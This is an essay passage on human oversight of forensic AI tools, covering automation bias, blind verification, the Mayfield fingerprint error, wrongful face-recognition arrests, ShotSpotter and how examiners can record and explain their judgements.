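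Specialists seem to know more about their limits. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners and super-recognizers both had some insight into their own accuracy, with more confident people tending to be more accurate. This is encouraging, but the finding is a comparison between people. An examiner can correctly believe she is good at comparing faces and still not know which of her conclusions are wrong.

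### Judging before seeing the score

As with the image examiners discussed earlier, the obvious remedy is to withhold the detector's score until the reviewer has recorded her opinion. This is a form of sequential disclosure, in which an examiner receives information in stages and writes down her opinion at each one, so that any change of mind is on record.

A reviewer who has formed her own opinion may still change it for the worse after seeing the detector's answer, or keep it when she should change it. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, fake news and the deepfakes from Groh's experiment. When the AI disagreed with a person's own choice, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases if it was right and in 20% if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not very well, and mostly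 stuck to their first opinion.

Applying the 20% to the earlier example gives a rough idea of what sequential disclosure could achieve. The reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of the false flags on her own. She rejects the other 90% at first, but accepts a fifth of those after seeing the score. She therefore accepts 28% of the false flags, so 1.4% of genuine items are classified as fake. This is well below the 3.65% from following the detector in 70% of cases, but still nearly three times the 0.5% from full independence.

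Berger and colleagues propose a way to preserve that independence. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In simulations using judgements that people had already made, this procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The meta-analysis's discouraging findings may not fully apply to this procedure, since most research on people and AI has tested advice rather than independent judgements.

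But the procedure does worse when the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues' percentages translate roughly into the following numbers for 1,000 decisions.

| How the disagreement ends | Correct answers when the AI is right (210 disagreements) | Correct answers when the AI is wrong (130 disagreements) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the AI's advice and decides | 71 | 104 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 |

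The tie-breaker gains more in the first column than it loses in the second because the AI is usually right. In the second column, the first person had correctly rejected the AI's answer, but the second person gave the same wrong answer as the AI more than half the time. Cases that mislead an AI evidently mislead many people too, even if they never see its answer.

The tie-breaking procedure was better at identifying positive cases in all 10 data sets but better at clearing negative ones in only five, which matters for a laboratory more worried about false flags than missed fakes. A laboratory also doesn't have to settle a disagreement by a vote. If the first examiner considers the contractor's video genuine and the detector flags it, she can look for the original phone or report that the findings conflict.

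The participants in the deepfake data were online volunteers, so the results may not apply to trained examiners. The closest evidence from professionals is medical. Among 109 dermatologists who assessed possible skin cancers, explaining the AI's advice did not improve on the advice alone, while independent judgement with a tie-breaker raised accuracy by three percentage points. However, this arrangement takes more staff, because between 22% and 49% of cases across the 10 datasets needed a second person.

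### What the order of a list can do

A procedure can direct an examiner's attention to the wrong place even when she has good judgement and full authority. When a database search returns 20 fingerprints, the software usually puts the most similar one first. In 2012, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues tested the effect of this order. They changed where the matching print appeared in candidate lists, then gave 3,680 lists to 23 fingerprint examiners as part of their normal casework.

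*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* tested whether examiners would favour the print that the software had apparently ranked as most similar. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of the candidate list, even when the right print was further down. They were also more likely to miss the right print when it was low on the list. No one told them to trust the ranking, and they were free to reject any candidate.

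Training on the dangers of software may not prevent this form of automation bias, because an examiner can fall into it without thinking "the computer must be right". She only has to look more carefully at the first few prints and expect less from the rest. The problem isn't limited to fingerprints, since the study of simulated face recognition searches also found that bias affected both what people perceived and what they decided.

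The software can remove the cause by hiding the rank order. It can shuffle the candidates and withhold their scores until the examiner has recorded a decision on each one. But if the right print is usually among the top three, an examiner working through a shuffled list of 20 will take longer on average to reach it. A laboratory that needs an urgent lead may reasonably keep the ranking, then have another examiner work from a shuffled list before anyone writes a report for court.

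Shuffling the candidate list also works only if the examiner looks at all of it. If she stops after finding a convincing candidate, the order still determines which prints she never examines, although it no longer favours the software's top choice. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* points out that laboratories need safeguards against missed matches as well as false ones, since a missed match can leave an offender free to commit more crimes.

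### The fingerprint from Madrid

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes what happened next.

An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked the features he could see and searched databases containing the prints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Oregon, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager. Green compared Mayfield's prints with the mark and concluded that Mayfield was its source. He then stopped comparing it with the other candidates' prints, as was the laboratory's usual practice.

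A retired examiner with 35 years of FBI experience confirmed the identification, and a unit chief agreed. A court-appointed fingerprint expert later reached the same conclusion. Green and all three reviewers were wrong. In May, after the FBI had arrested Mayfield, Spanish police identified the source as Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints weren't in the FBI database that Green had searched.

Green had the authority to reject every candidate, and he had made no identification in searches for at least seven other prints from Madrid. The other three experts could also have disagreed. Under the definition of human control given earlier, the main failure was in the experts' understanding of how much the resemblance could show.

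The two men's prints were unusually alike. Ten features that the FBI used to identify Mayfield also appeared in Daoud's print, in much the same arrangement. But the Office of the Inspector General found that the examiners could have avoided the mistake. After noticing the ten similarities, they began reasoning backwards from Mayfield's clear print, and thought they saw matching details in blurred parts of the mark. They also relied on tiny details, such as the shapes of pores, which vary even between two prints from the same finger.

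The whole upper left part of the mark looked different from Mayfield's fingerprint. Green decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person. He and his colleagues found similar explanations for other differences. Each explanation was plausible on its own, but together they required too many coincidences. Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but both later said they hadn't had time for a proper examination.

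The FBI laboratory had a chance to correct its error on 13 April, when Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later, before anyone had found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed, the FBI repeated that it was "absolutely confident". By then its examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim who had once represented a convicted terrorist. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in washing machine advertisements.

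The Inspector General was not persuaded that Mayfield's case was an example of automation bias, although some members of an international panel blamed the examiners' faith in the search software. The Inspector General reasoned that the examiners knew many searches did not lead to an identification, and that the software had offered 20 candidates rather than one answer. Green also chose the fourth candidate on the list rather than the first.

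The software contributed in a different way. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, so it could return only lookalikes, and one of them was unusually close. Much as in the example where the reviewer's error rate rises from 10% to 40%, the software had selected the kind of case people are most likely to get wrong. Even an examiner who didn't particularly trust the software would face this problem.

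### Blind verification

The second FBI examiner knew that Green had already identified Mayfield. Under blind verification, he would have compared the prints without knowing anyone else's conclusion. The Inspector General recommended procedures for blind verification, but did not find compelling evidence that its absence had caused the error. One reason was that the court's expert, who was not a colleague of the FBI examiners, made the same mistake.

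The court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so he was independent of the FBI but knew its conclusion before he began. His mistake shows that the error could happen without pressure from colleagues, but it doesn't show that an examiner who didn't know the FBI's conclusion would have made the same error.

Blinding the verifier would not have changed the ten similar features in the mark and Mayfield's print. If he had received only those two prints, he might have guessed that someone considered them a match, since laboratories rarely verify pairs that look nothing alike. The laboratory could have run a stronger test by giving him the mark with several similar prints, or by mixing identifications with cases in which the first examiner had excluded the candidate. He could not then have inferred the expected answer from the request.

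The Inspector General also wanted examiners to document the features of a mark before comparing it with anyone's print. This addresses the backward reasoning more directly than verification does, because an examiner who later reports another matching feature has to add it to the existing record. She may have a good reason for the addition, but a colleague can see it and ask her to explain.

It is best to take these precautions early. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* describes Dror's warning that small biases at the start of an investigation can "snowball" as later people build on them. The FBI's first comparison led to an investigation of Mayfield, and what investigators learned about him made the laboratory less willing to reconsider the comparison.

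### Test items with known answers

A laboratory can test whether its reviewers correct the detector by adding items of known origin to their casework. Ordinary cases can't show this, because the laboratory rarely learns whether a disputed item is genuine. For the bribery example, staff could record about 70 genuine clips and send them through the messaging app that raises the detector's false positive rate to 30%. The detector should wrongly flag about 20 of them. The laboratory would then give reviewers the wrongly flagged clips as if they were ordinary cases, mixed with some fakes that the detector flagged correctly. Without the fakes, a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

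Twenty false flags are enough to detect a serious problem. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 10% of them would confirm about two, while one who also follows the detector in 70% of cases would confirm about 15, a difference that is very unlikely to arise by chance. Measuring a reviewer's error rate precisely, or comparing two good reviewers, would require many more items.

The laboratory can test whether the detector's output causes a reviewer's errors by making a second batch of similar clips and withholding the output. If she confirms 15 of 20 false flags when she sees the score but calls only 2 of 20 comparable clips fake when she doesn't, the score is misleading her, and the laboratory should have her record an opinion before she sees it. If she gets 15 of 20 wrong in both batches, she can't recognise genuine video after this kind of compression. Hiding the score won't help, and she needs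 better methods or other evidence, such as the original file.

Reviewers may take more care if they recognise a test, so test items have to arrive through the usual channels and resemble real cases. The items also have to include current types of fake, because a reviewer who did well on the face swaps of two years ago may do no better than chance on this year's. A reviewer who receives only flagged items can't correct the detector's misses, so the laboratory should also send her some fakes that the detector failed to flag, mixed with genuine items, without labelling either.

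## Does a human decision-maker make the result accountable?

A reviewer who corrects few of a detector's errors might still be worth having, because a court can question a person but not a neural network. Suppose an expert testifies that the detector's flag strongly supports the claim that a bribery video is a face swap. The prosecutor asks which error rate she used, and she says it was measured on clean files. A messaging app had compressed the video, so the court gives the flag much less weight.

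The argument that human control makes a result accountable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A named person decided what the output meant.
2. That person can explain the decision.
3. That person had real power to decide otherwise.
4. Questioning that person will therefore reach the cause of an error.

The premises overlap with the five conditions for human control, but the conclusion also requires that the error came from this person's decision, or that they know where else it came from. The prosecutor succeeds because the expert chose the error rate herself. If the supplier had changed the detector without telling anyone, she could answer every question honestly and the court still wouldn't learn why the score was wrong.

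Accountability can also mean bearing the consequences of a mistake, or having to correct its cause. A police force can discipline a detective for a mistake without changing the procedure that led to it.

### The person nearest the failure

The third premise fails when the named person had little power. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person with limited control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

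One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought too much water was flowing. But no instrument directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. News reports mainly blamed human error.

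On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to. One pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. The accident report listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

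A forensic examiner could end up in a similar position if her software displayed "FAKE" without a score, her manager allowed ten minutes for each file and her name went on the report.

The human operator doesn't always get the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish points out that those accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. Forensic errors also tend to come to light slowly, which may give investigators time to look beyond the expert. But an expert who has signed a report is much easier to find than the engineer who trained the network.

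Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or that having a named decision-maker is a bad idea. She accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot be held accountable to society in the same way. Her objection applies most strongly to the reviewer with 20 seconds for each flag, and much less to an expert who could have tested the detector or declined to use it.

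### A reviewer as an argument for the software

Green (2021) makes a broader objection, based on 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He finds that people mostly cannot do the supervision these policies require. The policies still make questionable systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The vendor can then say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can blame the person who followed it.

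This objection applies to the conclusion as much as to the premises. If the real mistake was buying the system, questioning its user is unlikely to reveal that mistake, because the user probably had no part in the purchase.

Green proposes that an agency first be required to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. For a detector, the test items described in the previous section could supply part of the evidence. If reviewers in a trial confirmed 15 of 20 false flags, the agency could hardly present their review as a safeguard.

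Defenders of human control can reply in part that the first flaw Green identifies is a generalisation. Experiments on deepfakes and faces gave mixed results, and people sometimes corrected errors that software made on unfamiliar material. Expert testimony also differs from most oversight because an opposing lawyer has a strong interest in finding any mistakes.

Approval in advance has limits too. A city council could approve a good system after a careful hearing, and the system could still produce a false match the next day. If the police arrest someone because of that match, that person needs someone who can explain it. A defendant may therefore need both the institution's justification for using the system and an expert's testimony about the particular match.

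### Robert Williams and the blurry image

In 2018, someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search. The search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had been nowhere near the store. This account comes from *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams.

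Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor. She picked him, though she had not been in the store on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor footage. A detective applied for an arrest warrant, and the lawsuit alleged that he left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the search and the lineup were. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours.

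Green cites Detroit as an example of blame-shifting and describes the arrest as resting solely on the match, but there was also a lineup. After the software produced its result, the contractor compared faces, the detective assessed the evidence and a magistrate approved the warrant, but none of them added much independent information.

A lineup normally tests whether a witness recognises a suspect the police found by other means. When face recognition supplies the suspect, he is likely to resemble the offender even if he is innocent. Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public that the police had in effect used a computer to create a "rigged lineup" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

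Suppose, using invented figures, that a witness picks the suspect 70% of the time if he is guilty. If he is innocent, and the witness picks someone half the time from an ordinary lineup of six similar-looking people, the witness will pick him about one time in 12. The likelihood ratio of an identification is then 0.70 divided by 0.083, or about 8. But if the suspect is a lookalike from a database search, and a witness picks him 60% of the time although he is innocent, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Even if the witness is sincere, the identification is then almost worthless as evidence.

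The detective had some control over the outcome, since he could have asked where Williams was on the day of the theft. But the ACLU says Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time and did not train its officers in the dangers. Questioning the detective could reveal what he left out of the warrant application, but probably not why the city gave him the tool without any rules.

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* shows how hard it can be to get answers from an institution. Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021, and in June 2022 a judge granted his motion to make them hand over information. A year later, his lawyers asked the court to penalise the city for failing to provide a properly prepared witness to speak on its behalf. The parties settled in June 2024, more than four years after Williams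 was arrested.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The new rules for the police are more relevant to accountability. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets them out:

- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
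- A match and a lineup identification together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must sign off.
- A lineup may not use the photograph that the search returned. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, say how confident they are, and may not learn that software suggested anyone.
- Investigators and analysts must record details of each search on a form. If anyone is charged, the prosecutor receives the form, and the defence may then be able to obtain it.
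- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

The form has to include the quality of the original image and how many other photographs of the same person the database contained but the search did not return. The second item is unusually useful because a detective who sees only the match cannot know about the other photographs. If the database held five photographs of a man and the search returned only an old one, the other four are evidence against the match.

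The supervisors' signatures are probably the weakest of these safeguards, because a supervisor may trust a detective just as the detective trusted the software. The requirement for independent evidence is a stronger safeguard, because the detective has to find that evidence before anyone signs. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so someone outside the department can check whether the department follows its own rules.

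### Do police corroborate matches?

A police department's policy may treat a match as only an investigative lead, without anyone checking what officers do with it. The best recent evidence is a January 2025 Washington Post investigation. The reporters identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, according to Biometric Update, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. At 17 of those 40, the records weren't detailed enough to determine whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

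The figure of 15 out of 23 is the proportion of departments that made at least one uncorroborated arrest, not the proportion of arrests that lacked corroboration. The departments that shared records may also differ from those that refused. The 17 sets of records with little detail still matter, because nobody can hold an officer accountable for a check if the file doesn't show whether it happened. Fortune (2025) reports that police in most of the uncorroborated cases also failed to collect basic information such as alibis, and ignored contradictory evidence.

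More recent cases follow the same pattern. In 2025, police investigating the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which reported an 85% match with Jalil Richardson. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 86 days in jail and lost his job and his house. The sheriff's office denied that the match was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step anyone identified was a photo lineup, which police showed to the witness and his brother. With the invented figures above, two such identifications would have a combined likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, even if the two men judged independently.

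The sheriff had said about an earlier case that he would probably throw an investigator out of his office for offering a match as probable cause, the standard for an arrest. He seems to have known the right rule. Reason also cites the ACLU's count of at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of false matches. The count excludes cases that never became public, and an error rate can't be calculated from it without the total number of searches.

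A comparison by eye can also look like corroboration. In the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, the officer apparently relied on the match and on comparing the surveillance video with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. The software had selected her because she looked similar, so the officer's seeing the same resemblance added little. Her bank records showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the police chief in Fargo later said that his department did not "possess" face recognition and could only use federal systems. If so, the people who knew how the search worked were in a different organisation from the officer who had to justify the arrest.

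Courts may hold individual officers responsible. In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at this stage, to grant qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages.

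The ruling undermines the idea that an officer can escape responsibility by blaming the software, though the case is undecided and the ruling doesn't establish that the detective did anything wrong. According to the complaint, the department's own policy already treated a match as only a lead, so the detective may have had both the power and the instructions to look further. If so, he would deserve blame much more than the operators at Three Mile Island did.

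### From a gunshot alert to a murder charge

Gunshot detection separates the quick decision from the forensic one more clearly. ShotSpotter, which many American cities have used, locates loud bangs by comparing when the sound reaches several microphones. Software proposes a class, such as gunshot or firework. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and confirms or changes the class, usually within about a minute, so police can respond quickly. If prosecutors want to use the incident in court, a different employee analyses it again and writes a report.

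In May 2020, someone shot a passenger in the car of Michael Williams, a Chicago man unrelated to Robert Williams. Michael Williams said the shot had come from another car. Prosecutors charged him with murder, relying on silent security video and a ShotSpotter report that placed a gunshot near his car.

Williams's lawyers said that the software had first classified the sound as a firework and that a reviewer had changed this to a gunshot. They said an analyst had moved the location by about a mile months later, to where a camera had recorded the car. The company denied altering evidence. It said the coordinates had never changed and that only the street address attached to them was misleading. Prosecutors withdrew the acoustic evidence after the defence challenged it, and dropped the case in July 2021, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

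Critics of the system see the change from firework to gunshot as a warning about how much discretion its employees have, while the company presents such review as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. Both can be true. A reviewer with a minute to decide whether to alert the police may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed shooting. The same preference would be dangerous in a report for a murder trial, so the second analyst needs to start from the recording rather than the reviewer's classification.

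The classification also had little to do with the dispute. Both sides agreed that someone had fired a gun at or near the car. The prosecution said the shot came from inside it, and the defence said it came from a car alongside. A gunshot at that place and time is about equally probable under both propositions, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The lawyers could have questioned the reviewer and the analyst at length about the sound and the coordinates without finding out who had fired.

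### Can examiners explain a deepfake finding?

For deepfakes, the second premise may be the weakest. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) surveyed 59 people who work in or around digital forensics and cybersecurity, 46 of them in the United Kingdom. Only 13 felt confident they could detect a deepfake, and 42 said their employer had given them no guidance on deepfakes. Of the 51 who commented on AI detection tools, 14 called them ineffective and nine called them reasonably effective.

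The paper presents this as evidence about digital forensic units, but it surveyed individuals. Seventeen were academics, 13 worked in law enforcement or government, and four were digital forensic consultants. More than half of those who answered a question about casework had never analysed a deepfake. The paper dates the survey to 2024 but also describes recruiting participants at a 2025 conference, so one of the dates is probably wrong. The results are a reason for concern about training, but a court can't use them to judge how well prepared police laboratories are.

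Low confidence may also be appropriate. MacDermott cites a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants found the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. An examiner who doubts her ability to spot a deepfake by eye is then a better witness than one who trusts it, provided she can explain what her methods do show.

Forty-four respondents said they could use open-source tools at work, but an examiner who downloads a detector still needs error rates for material like the disputed file. MacDermott recommends practical training, standard procedures, process models and tools with explainable results. Some tools analyse a file's structure and origin, and an examiner can explain a mismatch in either more easily than a neural network's score.

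Even a well-trained examiner can explain only her own part of the work. Brandner and Louban interviewed German police staff, who described varied and very specific roles. Some choose AI products, and others adapt them or fit them into existing work. Investigators and data analysts may both explain findings in court. Rules and chains of responsibility differ between states and departments, so a defence lawyer may first have to work out whom to ask.

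Brandner and Louban conclude that making the police responsible as an organisation isn't enough. They want duties that match each person's tasks, and suggest ombudspersons to whom staff can report harmful or faulty uses of AI. Green instead proposes shifting responsibility from individual overseers to the institution. The two proposals are compatible if the police assign responsibility for each decision, including the decision to adopt the system.

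### Records of who was in control

An expert may believe that she reached her own conclusion even if the detector's score decided it. Her testimony alone can't settle whether the score did, but records that she and the laboratory made at the time can help.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The original output, with the software version, settings and any other candidates | Whether the report left out something that weakened the result |
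| The examiner's judgement before she saw the output, with the time | Whether the output changed her mind |
| Her reasons for agreeing or disagreeing | Whether she relied on anything besides the output |
| How often she overrides the software, separately for correct and incorrect outputs | Whether her disagreements improve the results |
| The institution's reasons for adopting the system | Who approved it, and on what evidence |

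The separation in the fourth row is essential because a single override rate can mislead, though Green also wants agencies to track overrides. Suppose two examiners each review 200 test items, and the detector gets 20 of them wrong. Both examiners override it 20 times, a rate of 10%, so they look equally independent. The first overrides 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and four of the 180 correct ones, which leaves eight errors. The second overrides two wrong outputs and 18 correct ones, which leaves 36 errors, nearly twice as many as the detector made alone.

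An examiner's reasons should also be specific enough for someone else to check. "I examined the video and agree with the detector" would fit any file. If the reason is "The edge of the jaw flickers in 14 frames, but not in the genuine clips I recorded on the same phone", another examiner can look at those frames and compare them with the clips.

The records also have to reach someone with a reason to use them. Detroit's search forms go to the prosecutor and may reach the defence from there. A lawyer who receives only the final report on the bribery video can ask the expert why she considers it a face swap, but he won't know that she wrote "no visible signs of manipulation" at 10:15, opened the detector's result at 10:20 and changed her mind by 10:30.
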